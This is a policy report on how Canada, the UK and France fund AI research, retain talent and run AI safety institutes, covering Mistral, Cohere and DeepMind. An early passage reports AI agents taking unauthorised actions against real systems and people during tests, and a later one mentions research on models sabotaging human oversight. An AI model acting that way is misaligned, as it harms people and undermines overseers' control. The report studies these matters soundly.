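# How Canada, the United Kingdom and France have shaped AI safety capacity

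## What a middle power in AI is, and what would count as influence

Canada, the United Kingdom and France have some of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, but companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable models. The three governments want to influence how safe those models are. They fund research, run safety institutes, test foreign models, host summits and pass laws. Judging whether these efforts work requires defining some terms and then setting a standard of evidence.

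### Frontier models, and why their home matters

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data to do many kinds of task, such as translating a contract, writing software or explaining a blood test. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and people in the field measure this in compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

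Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and stay under human oversight. It overlaps with work on safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. A filter that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes limits what a user can get out of a model, whereas alignment concerns what the model itself does when it works through a long task and nobody watches each step.

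In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the rules that countries outside the United States and China have adopted or proposed.

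The developer's location matters because developers determine much of what makes a model safe or dangerous before anyone else uses it. Every product that runs on a model inherits the model's abilities, and inspecting one product will not reveal them all. A French hospital regulator can reject a diagnostic tool that runs on an American model, but it cannot require the American company to leave certain data out of training or delay a launch until the model passes a test. The European Union's AI Act, which applies in France, places some duties on foreign developers that sell in Europe. Canada and the UK have no equivalent, and their rules mostly apply to the firms that buy, host or deploy a model.

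Depending on foreign suppliers also creates a risk of losing access. George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, wants the UK to have its own AI because foreign suppliers could cut it off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The French company Mistral has pitched its open model Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

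Safety and access need different measures. A domestic model keeps a ministry running if an American supplier withdraws, but it does not make the American model safer. Someone can still use the American model to mount a cyberattack on Canada, even if no Canadian subscribes to it. Spending on "sovereign AI" therefore adds to a country's AI safety capacity (the people, money, access, tools and legal powers it can use to understand and reduce risks from advanced AI) only if some of the money goes to that purpose.

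### Two meanings of "middle power"

"Middle power" is an old term in international relations that scholars still dispute. They have classified states by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how diplomats describe their own country. Canada is the standard example, since its diplomats claimed the label after 1945. Britain and France fit badly because both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and many scholars would call them great powers.

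Writers on AI adopted the term but used it more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the two countries where frontier developers work. Schwab and colleagues adapted that usage and dropped the requirement of wealth, which would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, two countries with some of the most demanding draft laws in the survey. On their definition, an AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model at the point where a company creates it. But it has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some say over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Because the definition depends on a country's place in the AI economy, it puts Britain and France in the same category as Canada and Kenya.

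Canada, the UK and France rank high among middle powers in AI. Schwab and colleagues scored nineteen middle powers out of 10 on a composite of economic weight, defence, resources and computing, diplomacy, domestic institutions and participation in international AI governance. France came first with 8.15, the UK second with 8.08 and Canada sixth with 6.74. All three did worst on resources and computing, where France scored 5.42, the UK 4.78 and Canada 4.50, but they scored around 9 for participation in international AI governance. A country's composite score was a poor guide to the rules it had adopted.

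### Mistral, Cohere and Google DeepMind

Whether a country hosts a frontier developer depends on the threshold used. Schwab and colleagues used 10^26 operations of training compute (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the figure in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers. They counted a country as a host if a company headquartered there had trained a model at or above that level by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, both train general-purpose models but fell below the threshold.

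Mistral has since built something larger. Its Large 4 model, which went into public preview on 6 October 2026, has one trillion parameters. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, put the duration at roughly two months. Mistral gave no compute total in its announcement, but those figures allow a rough one. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that speed. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds, so:

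3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

Faster 8-bit arithmetic could double the estimate, and later refinement of the model adds some compute. Even so, Large 4's training compute is probably below California's threshold, which would keep France an AI middle power. It is probably above 10^25 operations, the lower threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

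Compute measures the effort put into a model, though, and a model trained with an ordinary amount can still matter for safety. Mistral reports that Large 4 ranks among the top five models in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. On one test in that index, which requires reproducing and then patching a real software flaw, it scored 82%, the highest of any model. Its lead is partly due to other companies' caution, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused the task and scored near zero. Mistral also planned to publish the weights, which would let anyone with enough hardware run the model and leave no authority able to recall it. In this one domain, France has a domestic company whose choices affect risks abroad. French officials can deal with that company directly, but this doesn't give them similar influence over OpenAI or Anthropic.

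On 29 October 2026, the Canadian government committed up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere will keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, invest at least C$1.7 billion in computing in Canada by 2030, and keep working with the government's Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages, so it could withhold later payments.

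Cohere's headquarters are less simple than that promise suggests, because in September the company had reached terms to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the merged company would keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Cohere markets the arrangement as transatlantic sovereign AI. If the merged company ever trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, Canada will stop being an AI middle power on Schwab's definition, and Germany might too.

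The purpose of the definition favours counting the UK as a middle power, although a literal reading would exclude it because Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, was founded in London and is still based there. The definition is meant to capture whether a government can regulate where a model's abilities take shape. Google, a Californian company, has owned DeepMind since 2014, and in August 2026 it moved the management of its main AI models further from the British government's reach. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reported that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, was giving up the day-to-day running of the laboratory to become its chair and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had moved to California within the previous year, bringing oversight of the Gemini models with him, and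 answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

The UK still has real power over DeepMind's London operation. Its employment and data protection law applies there, and it decides which foreign researchers get visas. Since 2022 ministers have also had wider powers to block foreign takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, though these came too late to affect Google's purchase of DeepMind. Many people with frontier AI experience live close enough for the UK civil service to recruit them, which neither Canada nor France can match. But the UK cannot decide what goes into Gemini's training or when Google releases the next version. Parliament could in theory put duties on model development in Britain, but Google could respond by moving more of the work to California, where it already makes those decisions. This report therefore counts the UK as an AI middle power, though one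 with unusually good access to a frontier developer's staff.

### From public money to a changed decision

Any influence a government has over frontier AI develops in several steps. The government first uses public money and people to build expertise and sometimes to gain access, such as a developer's permission to test a model before its public release. Experts with access then produce findings, tools and proposals. In the last step, a developer or another government decides to do something it would not otherwise have done.

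The chain can break at any point. A doctoral student on a Canadian grant may take a job in San Francisco. A safety institute may hire excellent staff, but a company may refuse them access to an unreleased model. Or the institute may get access and find a flaw, but have no power to make anyone fix it. Governments tend to report on the early steps because dollars, staff, papers and signatures are easy to count, but a country can have many of these inputs and outputs without having any influence.

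A claim of influence needs an identifiable change, such as a later release date, a stronger safeguard, a new training method or a clause in another country's law. "Productive dialogue" does not count. Who reports the change also matters. Safety institutes have budgets to defend and ministers have summits to justify, so their word alone is weak evidence. A developer's admission that outsiders found something its own staff had missed is stronger evidence because the company gains little by it, although companies also like to look cooperative. The strongest evidence is a record that both sides confirm or that an outsider can check.

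The hardest part of showing influence is establishing whether the change would have happened anyway. Suppose British testers find a way around a model's safeguards and the developer closes the gap before launch. If the developer's own team had logged the same flaw a week earlier, the British work confirmed the decision but did not cause it. Timing, internal documents and comparisons with similar models that nobody outside the developer tested all help to settle such cases.

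By this test, Cohere's promise to "keep working" with the Canadian AI Safety Institute may prove useful but is so far only evidence of access. The source is the government that made the investment, and the wording implies that the cooperation began before the money arrived. The announcement also identifies no model or safeguard that Cohere changed as a result. Mistral's testing of Large 4 with "state authorities" before publishing the weights is likewise only evidence of access until someone shows that the authorities' findings changed the model or delayed its release.

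This demanding standard will miss some influence. Developers often let governments test unreleased models only in confidence, so a real fix may leave no public trace. People also carry ideas between universities, governments and companies without recording it. A lack of public evidence is therefore a reason to withhold credit, but it does not prove that nothing happened.

Influence on alignment research also needs to be assessed separately from influence on norms, because a research result can spread without any government's consent. If a Montreal laboratory publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, an engineer at Anthropic can try it the next day. Evidence of influence would be a developer using the method in training or testing, with citations and downloads as weaker signs.

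Norms are shared expectations about what developers and states ought to do, and they bind only as far as the parties that matter accept them. Evidence of influence over norms would be a government adopting a proposed text, or a company behaving differently because of it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes Britain's G20 presidency as a chance to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China join. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts more weight on coalitions, arguing that middle powers can preserve some technological choice together although none can match American or Chinese AI alone. A coalition could do that without changing how anyone trains a frontier model.

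### Timeline

- **March 2017:** Canada funds the first national AI strategy, which the research organisation CIFAR runs.
- **November 2023:** The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launches the body that is now AISI.
- **November 2024:** Canada opens the Canadian AI Safety Institute.
- **January–February 2025:** France creates INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, and hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
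- **February 2026:** The UK government publishes the second International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.
- **August 2026:** Google concentrates its AI leadership in California.
- **October 2026:** Mistral previews Large 4, and Canada commits up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere.
- **December 2026:** Chatham House urges the UK to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails on AI.

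## How public research money built AI talent, and where the talent went

Funding research is the oldest way Canada, the UK and France affect AI. Their public money supported much of the science behind today's frontier models and trained many of the people who build them. This funding gave governments no say over where those people later worked. Many joined American companies, some without leaving Toronto, London or Paris.

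### Canada's early bet

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity funded by governments and private donors, helped bring the British computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it backed a research programme led by Hinton on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Most computer scientists had lost interest in the method. The sums were small, but the programme kept Hinton in regular contact with Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Yann LeCun in New York. The three later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

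In 2012 Hinton and two Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that recognised images far better than its rivals. After its success, American companies wanted the people who understood the method. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, US firms drove the commercial use of Canadian breakthroughs mainly by buying Canadian research ventures and hiring Canadian-trained researchers.

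The federal government responded in 2017 with the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. It supported three institutes (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton) and created the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. A chair is a renewable five-year award that helps a university pay a professor and run a laboratory. The holder can also work for a company. C$86.5 million of the strategy's first C$125 million was for chairs, according to The Logic's *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*.

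According to CIFAR (2021), 57 researchers had taken their first faculty job in Canada as chairs by early 2021, and the institutes had trained 1,200 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. Davidson (2026) reported for CIFAR, in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, that the programme has since grown to 143 chairs and that more than 250 graduate students finish their studies at the institutes each year.

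The programme nearly ran out of money. In July 2025 CIFAR and the institutes asked the federal government for C$186 million to keep it running to 2036, but the autumn budget did not include the money. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that CIFAR committed the last C$24 million of its C$162.2 million in May 2026. Two weeks later, the government promised in a new national strategy, "AI for All", to expand the programme to nearly 200 chairs.

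Some of these announcements overlap. The table draws mainly on two Government of Canada sources, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* for the years to 2024 and *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) for June 2026.

| Announcement | Amount and period | What it pays for | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 budget | C$125 million, 2017–2022 | Chairs, institutes, training | Yes |
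| 2021 budget | C$443.8 million, to 2031 | CIFAR's programmes (C$208 million), institutes' work with business (C$60 million), computing for researchers (C$40 million), standards (C$8.6 million), industry clusters | Yes |
| 2024 autumn statement | C$174 million | Includes C$24 million more for the institutes' work with business | Yes |
| May 2026 chairs | C$24 million, five years | 22 new chairs and 20 renewals | No, the end of an existing fund |
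| June 2026 strategy, programmes | Over C$2 billion | AI adoption, training, more chairs, C$130 million to commercialise research, C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Partly |
| June 2026 strategy, computing | Over C$2 billion | Public and commercial computing | No, existing commitments |
| October 2026 | Up to C$1.6 billion, in stages | Shares in Cohere | Yes, but an investment |

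The two sums of C$2 billion in June 2026 are separate. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) described the first as covering a mixture of new and already announced measures. CIFAR already had 143 chairs, the starting point used in University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*, so the government's promise adds fewer than 60. McLauchlan (2026) reported roughly 70 more appointments in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* because the government counted up from 130.

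Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the Cohere investment at Mila on 29 October 2026. It is worth up to twice the C$743 million that Ottawa had put into the Pan-Canadian strategy in its three earlier rounds, and almost ten times the fund CIFAR had just exhausted. The investment gives the government a stake on which it may make a profit, and is not research funding. Carney listed 1,000 technical jobs by 2030 among Cohere's commitments. Cohere also promised research partnerships and openings for students, but he gave no figures for these. Mila, which is funded separately, received C$36 million from Québec in February 2026 and was negotiating "tens of millions" more from Ottawa in September to develop open-source AI, according to BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026).

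### France and the United Kingdom

France followed Canada a year later. In March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron promised about €1.5 billion for AI by 2022 and asked Inria, the national institute for computer science, to coordinate the research. The state then chose four university-based institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice, and gave them a total of about €75 million for chairs, doctorates and work with companies. It also bought Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that academics can use for free if they publish their results.

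A second phase, in November 2021, had a headline figure of €2.2 billion, of which about €1.5 billion was public. It shifted the emphasis from research to training and business use of AI. In 2024 the government selected nine "AI clusters", with about €360 million, to expand teaching and research. The nine included the four earlier institutes, so the programme was partly a renewal. The €109 billion that Macron announced in February 2025 was mostly private investment in data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that France set aside €100 million to recruit foreign scientists in all fields under its "Choose France for Science" programme, alongside €500 million over two years from the EU.

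Britain distributed its public research money through the research councils, the public bodies that award grants to universities, and much of it paid for doctorates. In 2018 the government announced an AI "sector deal" of up to £950 million, including about £340 million from existing budgets. UK Research and Innovation, the councils' parent body, then put £100 million into sixteen doctoral centres for about 1,000 students and another £46 million into fellowships for established researchers. It put £117 million into twelve more centres, and ministers announced that funding again in October 2023 as part of a skills package. The Alan Turing Institute, which the government and five universities set up in 2015, received £42 million over its first five years and £100 million in a later five-year award.

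Public computing in Britain has had a more erratic history. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, opened fully in 2025. In October 2023, a Conservative government promised £800 million for a larger machine in Edinburgh. A Labour government withdrew the money in August 2024, then promised up to £750 million for the same machine in June 2025.

Canada paid to keep particular professors, Britain paid mostly for students and equipment, and France spread its money over regional institutions. Canada's results are the easiest to follow because it funded individuals and CIFAR publishes their names.

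### Who stayed

The best evidence on whether graduates stay in Canada comes from tax returns. *Retention of science, technology, engineering, mathematics and computer science graduates in Canada* (2025), a Statistics Canada study, linked the records of people who graduated from publicly funded institutions between 2010 and 2020 to their later tax files. It counted anyone who filed a Canadian return as still in the country, an imperfect measure because some people stay and don't file. The study covers whole fields of science rather than AI, and it doesn't show where those who left went.

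Three years after graduating, 86% of Canadian computer science graduates from the later cohorts were still filing taxes in Canada, as were 68% of international graduates. Retention was lower among doctoral graduates, who are the most likely to do frontier research. Across all the sciences in the study, 83% of Canadians with new doctorates were still filing after three years, compared with only 54% of international students.

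Graduates of more prestigious universities were also more likely to leave. Among Canadian computer science graduates, 77% of those from universities in the world's top 100 were still filing taxes in Canada, compared with 90% of those from other universities. However, both sets of figures improved over the decade. The share of international science graduates still in Canada after three years rose from 51% for the class of 2010 to 65% for the class of 2018.

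Older evidence on AI specifically is less reassuring. Goodmans' *Scale AI Invests $10 Million to Create AI University Chairs Across Canada* cited a report by the Montréal company Element AI on where researchers went after their doctorates, which put Canada's inflow at 33% and its outflow at 45%. Research Money's *Public-private partnerships can help reverse the AI brain drain* reported, from an interview with Amii co-founder Randy Goebel, that only two of the roughly 80 graduate students he had supervised still worked in Alberta, though some of the others may have stayed in Canada, in cities such as Toronto.

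The chairs are easier to trace. In CIFAR's alphabetical directory, 13 of the first 100 entries list a company as well as a university. Six list Google or DeepMind, and one, for Roger Grosse of Toronto, lists Anthropic. The other companies are Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung, ServiceNow, Hugging Face and Cohere. The true share could be higher or lower, because some entries are out of date. Michael Bowling's still lists DeepMind, which has closed its Edmonton office, and Jeff Clune's omits Recursive Superintelligence, the start-up Clune recently co-founded.

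Few chairs appear to have left outright. *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (The Canadian Press, via paNOW, 2026) reports that the institutes' July 2025 letter named Elon Musk's xAI, MIT and the Swiss university ETH Zurich as places that had taken chairs in previous years. The institutes were asking for money, so they had good reason to emphasize the threat, and they gave examples rather than a departure rate.

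International comparisons cover all three countries but disagree widely. Science|Business reported data from Interface, a Berlin think tank, showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers in France fell by 45% in 2025, while Germany's rose by 65%, to more than 17,000, and Italy's more than doubled. These changes are poor evidence about emigration, because people do not change countries that fast, and they probably partly reflect how the data classify jobs.

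Other studies found that France was gaining talent. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, and *The Economist* found that more tech workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, with France the largest net destination, according to Learning News. In June 2026, the consultancy BCG, which followed 221 million highly skilled professionals, recorded gains for France in every category of talent. These studies count wider groups than Interface does, so they could show a gain for France even if AI researchers were leaving. An earlier Interface report from 2024, cited by Euronews (2026), found that France lost more AI professionals than it gained.

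The direction is clearer for Canada, which had a negative net flow of AI talent in 2025. ThePrint reported that Canada scored −7.1 on the measure in Stanford University's annual AI Index, compared with −2.4 for Germany and −16.9 for India. Canada also fell out of the top three destinations for highly skilled workers in BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026). Osman (2025), in *Highly educated and skilled immigrants are twice as likely to leave Canada*, reported that a Conference Board of Canada study found above-average departure rates among immigrant software, AI and cybersecurity workers.

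Britain has a large pool of AI talent, but there is less data on where those people move. *Understanding the Skills Gap between Higher Education and Industry in the UK* (2024) cites a count of LinkedIn profiles in which over 100,000 people in Britain listed AI skills, 6% of the world total. Few of them do research. In BCG's June 2026 data, English-speaking countries were losing ground to continental Europe as destinations for people with doctorates.

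Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. This does not bring back the people who left earlier, but it gives Canada, Britain and France a chance to recruit, and Canada has begun to do so. In August 2026, Canadian universities announced 64 hires from abroad in all fields, many of them from Harvard, MIT and other American institutions, with C$504 million in federal money over eight years, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S* (2026).

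### Five researchers and a company sale

A handful of people can start a company or a field, so averages can't show the moves that mattered most for frontier AI. Hinton's career is one example. In 2013 Google bought the small company that he, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed after AlexNet. Hinton then divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade, while Sutskever left Google in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. Canadian grants had helped to train Sutskever, but the Canadian government had no share in OpenAI and no role in its decisions.

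In May 2023 Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His decade at the company made the warning harder to dismiss, but it is difficult to name a Google product or training decision that changed because he was there. His public influence came after he left.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which put the whole laboratory under foreign ownership while its staff stayed in Britain. To keep some control, the founders obtained a contractual promise that Google would set up an ethics board and would not put their technology to military use. The board's work never became public, and years of later talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence failed in 2021. In 2025 Google removed a broader pledge against using AI for weapons from its published principles. The conditions did not last, even though British researchers had more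 bargaining power at the time of the sale than they were likely to have again.

The French company Mistral grew out of foreign-owned laboratories in Paris. Arthur Mensch took a doctorate at Inria and then worked at DeepMind in Paris. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix did doctoral research at Meta's Paris laboratory while enrolled at French institutions, and helped to build Meta's first Llama model. The three founded Mistral in 2023. French public money funded their education, and American companies gave them experience of training very large models, which no French university could offer.

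LeCun had hired many of the people in that Paris laboratory. He trained in Paris, worked with Hinton in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher, spent most of his career in the United States and joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. At the end of 2025 he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris-based company that builds models of how the physical world behaves. France thus regained one of its best-known scientists after almost four decades, as an employer rather than a public researcher. LeCun has long argued that others exaggerate catastrophic risk, so France did not gain an ally on that issue.

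Canada has had similar returns and losses. Joelle Pineau led Meta's fundamental AI research before joining Canada's Cohere in 2025, and she keeps her chair at McGill. Bengio co-founded Element AI in 2016 to turn Mila's research into products. The company raised $340 million before California's ServiceNow bought it in 2020, according to The Logic.

### Why they go, and why some stay without staying public

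Money is the most obvious reason. The C$24 million that CIFAR awarded in May 2026 comes to about C$114,000 a year for each of the 42 chairs over their five-year terms. A professor also has a salary and other grants, but a frontier developer can pay a senior researcher several times the combined total, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few people packages worth more than US$100 million. Canada's recent foreign hires in all fields cost about C$1 million a year each. The comparison is loose because the two programmes cover different expenses, but it suggests Ottawa has started to pay more to attract newcomers than to keep the AI researchers it has.

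Computing power may matter more to people who want to work on the largest models. Isambard-AI, which serves researchers across Britain, has on paper a little over half the peak speed of the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4. A comparable training run would occupy the entire machine for more than three months, and Mistral is itself behind the frontier developers. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasted the Canadian government's C$2 billion commitment to computing with the C$13 billion that Meta plans to spend on a single data centre in Alberta.

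Visa rules also make it easier for Canadians than for British or French citizens to work in the United States. Under the North American trade agreement, a Canadian citizen with an American job offer in a listed profession can work there for up to three years with little paperwork. British and French citizens usually need a scarcer visa, and since September 2025 American employers have had to pay US$100,000 for many new ones. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) judged that such changes may be pushing both American and foreign talent elsewhere. The Canadian government promised in its June strategy to speed up entry for AI workers and make permanent residence easier. These measures would address the weak retention of foreign doctoral graduates more directly than additional chairs would.

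Employment law also affects where researchers go. California refuses to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, the contract terms that stop staff from joining a rival, so a researcher there can move between frontier developers within days. British courts will enforce a reasonable one, and DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers in London to stay out of the industry for up to a year. French employers must compensate the person they restrict. Ontario banned most such clauses in 2021. A non-compete can keep a researcher in London, but it also keeps them out of start-ups there, and the field changes a lot in a year. Such a clause would not normally prevent a move into government.

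Many researchers can work for an American employer without leaving their home country. CIFAR counted more than 45 new laboratories that multinational companies had opened in Canada by 2021, and presented them as a success. The laboratories kept people, salaries and some teaching in the country. But a Montréal researcher in a Google laboratory, whom migration statistics count as retained, works on Google's priorities, needs Google's permission to publish, and is not available to evaluate Google's models for the government.

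DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017 and closed it in 2023. The three professors who had led it, Bowling, Richard Sutton and Patrick Pilarski, were still at the University of Alberta in May 2026, when CIFAR renewed their chairs. They had kept their university posts throughout, so the public programme gave them a reason to stay when DeepMind left. This is some of the best evidence that the chairs help keep researchers in Canada, although Sutton in particular had deep roots in Edmonton and might have stayed anyway.

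### Loss or foothold

The institutes reasonably regard emigration as a loss. A professor who leaves a country stops training students there, and its government cannot hire evaluators from among researchers who have moved abroad. Cohen (2026), in *State of AI in Canada*, argued that Canada's progress had been too slow, fragmented and modest to preserve its early lead while the UK, France and others spent more.

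A country's falling share of the world's AI publications is weaker evidence of decline than it looks. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that Canada's share halved between 2000 and 2025, from 3.32% to 1.67%, and France's fell from 4.82% to 1.66%. But the American share also fell, from 27.56% to 12.01%, and few would conclude that the United States lost its researchers. These shares fell because China and other countries published far more.

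The opposite view is that emigrants carry ideas and contacts into frontier AI companies. Someone who understands alignment may do more good inside Anthropic than in a Canadian university with no access to its models. The strongest example is David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, whose chair CIFAR renewed in May 2026. While on leave from the university, he led a team at Anthropic that built tests of whether a model could sabotage human oversight. Anthropic used tests of this kind on later models, and Duvenaud has since returned to Toronto. This counts as influence because a frontier developer adopted safety work led by a researcher whom Canadian public money supports.

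It is less clear how much credit Canada deserves. Anthropic hired Duvenaud, paid for the work and supplied the models, and it might have hired someone else to do much the same. Canada supported a researcher good enough for Anthropic to want and had a job waiting when he wanted to return, but no Canadian government official chose the subject. The work shows that a researcher funded by Canada influenced alignment research, but it is much weaker evidence that Canada itself has influence.

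The disagreement is largely about whether researchers keep ties to their home country. Those who hold a second post there, or return, can share knowledge of frontier models with students and officials, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement. If they leave for good, the country loses that benefit. Sutskever's training in Toronto shaped OpenAI, but it gave Canada no way to affect what OpenAI did next.

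Companies also gain influence through these contacts, because a country that relies on researchers with company posts for its link to the frontier will get some of its policy advice from those companies' employees. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* that the council includes both Bengio and Sanja Fidler. CIFAR's directory lists Fidler at both Nvidia and the University of Toronto. Nvidia sells the chips that Canada's computing plans require and is investing in Cohere alongside the government. Fidler's expertise is obvious, and the overlap may do no harm.

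### How many work on safety

Only a small part of this talent works on safety. CIFAR runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and by February 2026 it had funded sixteen projects, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). The four newest received C$165,000 each for a year, and chairs led three of them. If a different chair had led each of the sixteen projects, they would make up 11% of the 143 chairs. This is a rough guide, because some project leaders are not chairs and some chairs, such as Grosse, do safety research with other funding. Bengio now works mostly on safety and founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, in 2025.

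The proportion seems similar among Britain's doctoral centres. One of the sixteen that opened in 2019 had safe AI in its title, as did one of the twelve in the later round, although students at the other centres can also choose the topic. France's 2018 strategy prioritised health, transport, the environment and defence.

Recruitment is not clearly moving towards safety. Three-quarters of the chairs that CIFAR awarded in May 2026 went to people affiliated with Amii. In 2025, Amii told Hemmadi that it was looking for researchers from outside computer science who could apply AI in their own fields. The June strategy allocated more than twice as much money to commercialising research as to the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

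CIFAR funds excellent researchers and leaves the direction of their work to them, which is how it came to support neural networks when few others would. The same freedom means its money can increase the risks from AI as well as reduce them. The batch of renewals that kept Duvenaud in Toronto also included Clune, whose new company, valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round, is trying to build AI that improves itself.

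## How the three safety bodies are funded, staffed and empowered

Between November 2023 and January 2025, Britain, Canada and France each set up a body to provide staff the government could direct to find out quickly what a particular model can do. Grants like CIFAR's don't allow this, because professors choose what they study. Britain hired a large technical team inside a ministry. Canada opened a small office in a ministry and sent much of the research money to universities. France asked four existing public organisations to work together under one name. None of the three bodies can order a developer to do anything.

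The British budget and staff figures in the table come from the AI Security Institute's own page as of mid-2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is the source for the October increase.

| | AISI | Canadian AI Safety Institute | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, out of a taskforce formed in April 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Reason | To give ministers their own tests of frontier models | To build up the science of AI safety, at home and with allies | To pool the state's scattered expertise in evaluating AI |
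| Place in government | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Office in the federal industry department | Joint programme of existing bodies, under the defence secretariat and the economy ministry |
| Budget | £66 million a year (mid-2026), plus £120 million with no stated period (October 2026) | C$50 million over five years (2024), and C$50 million in the new strategy (June 2026) | No separate public figure |
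| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations teams (mid-2026) | Federal officials, with university researchers on grants | Employees of the member bodies |
| Leadership | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors (November 2026) | Federal officials; two academics direct the CIFAR programme (2025) | The defence secretariat and the economy ministry, jointly (2025) |
| Tasks | Testing models, research on safeguards and alignment, advice to ministers | Research, evaluations, work with allied institutes | National security risks, support for regulators, tests of performance and reliability |
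| Power to compel a developer | None | None | None of its own |

### From a taskforce to a directorate

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a temporary team modelled on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June and answered to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built frontier AI models. He later reported that the responsible department had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

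The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. In November, during the Bletchley Park summit, it made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its staff are civil servants and it has no legal existence apart from the department. This puts its researchers close to the people they advise and lets them work with the intelligence agencies. Ministers can also give them new tasks without drafting a contract. But no Act of Parliament protects AISI's remit, budget or independence, so a minister can change any of them without a vote.

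AISI has remained in place through two changes of prime minister, but its leadership has changed quickly. Its first director was Oliver Ilott, a career civil servant. By mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The present directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, were in post by 30 November 2026, when AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete, who now co-leads the institute under a Labour government, was previously Sunak's adviser on AI and helped set up the original taskforce under his Conservative government.

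### The change of name in 2025

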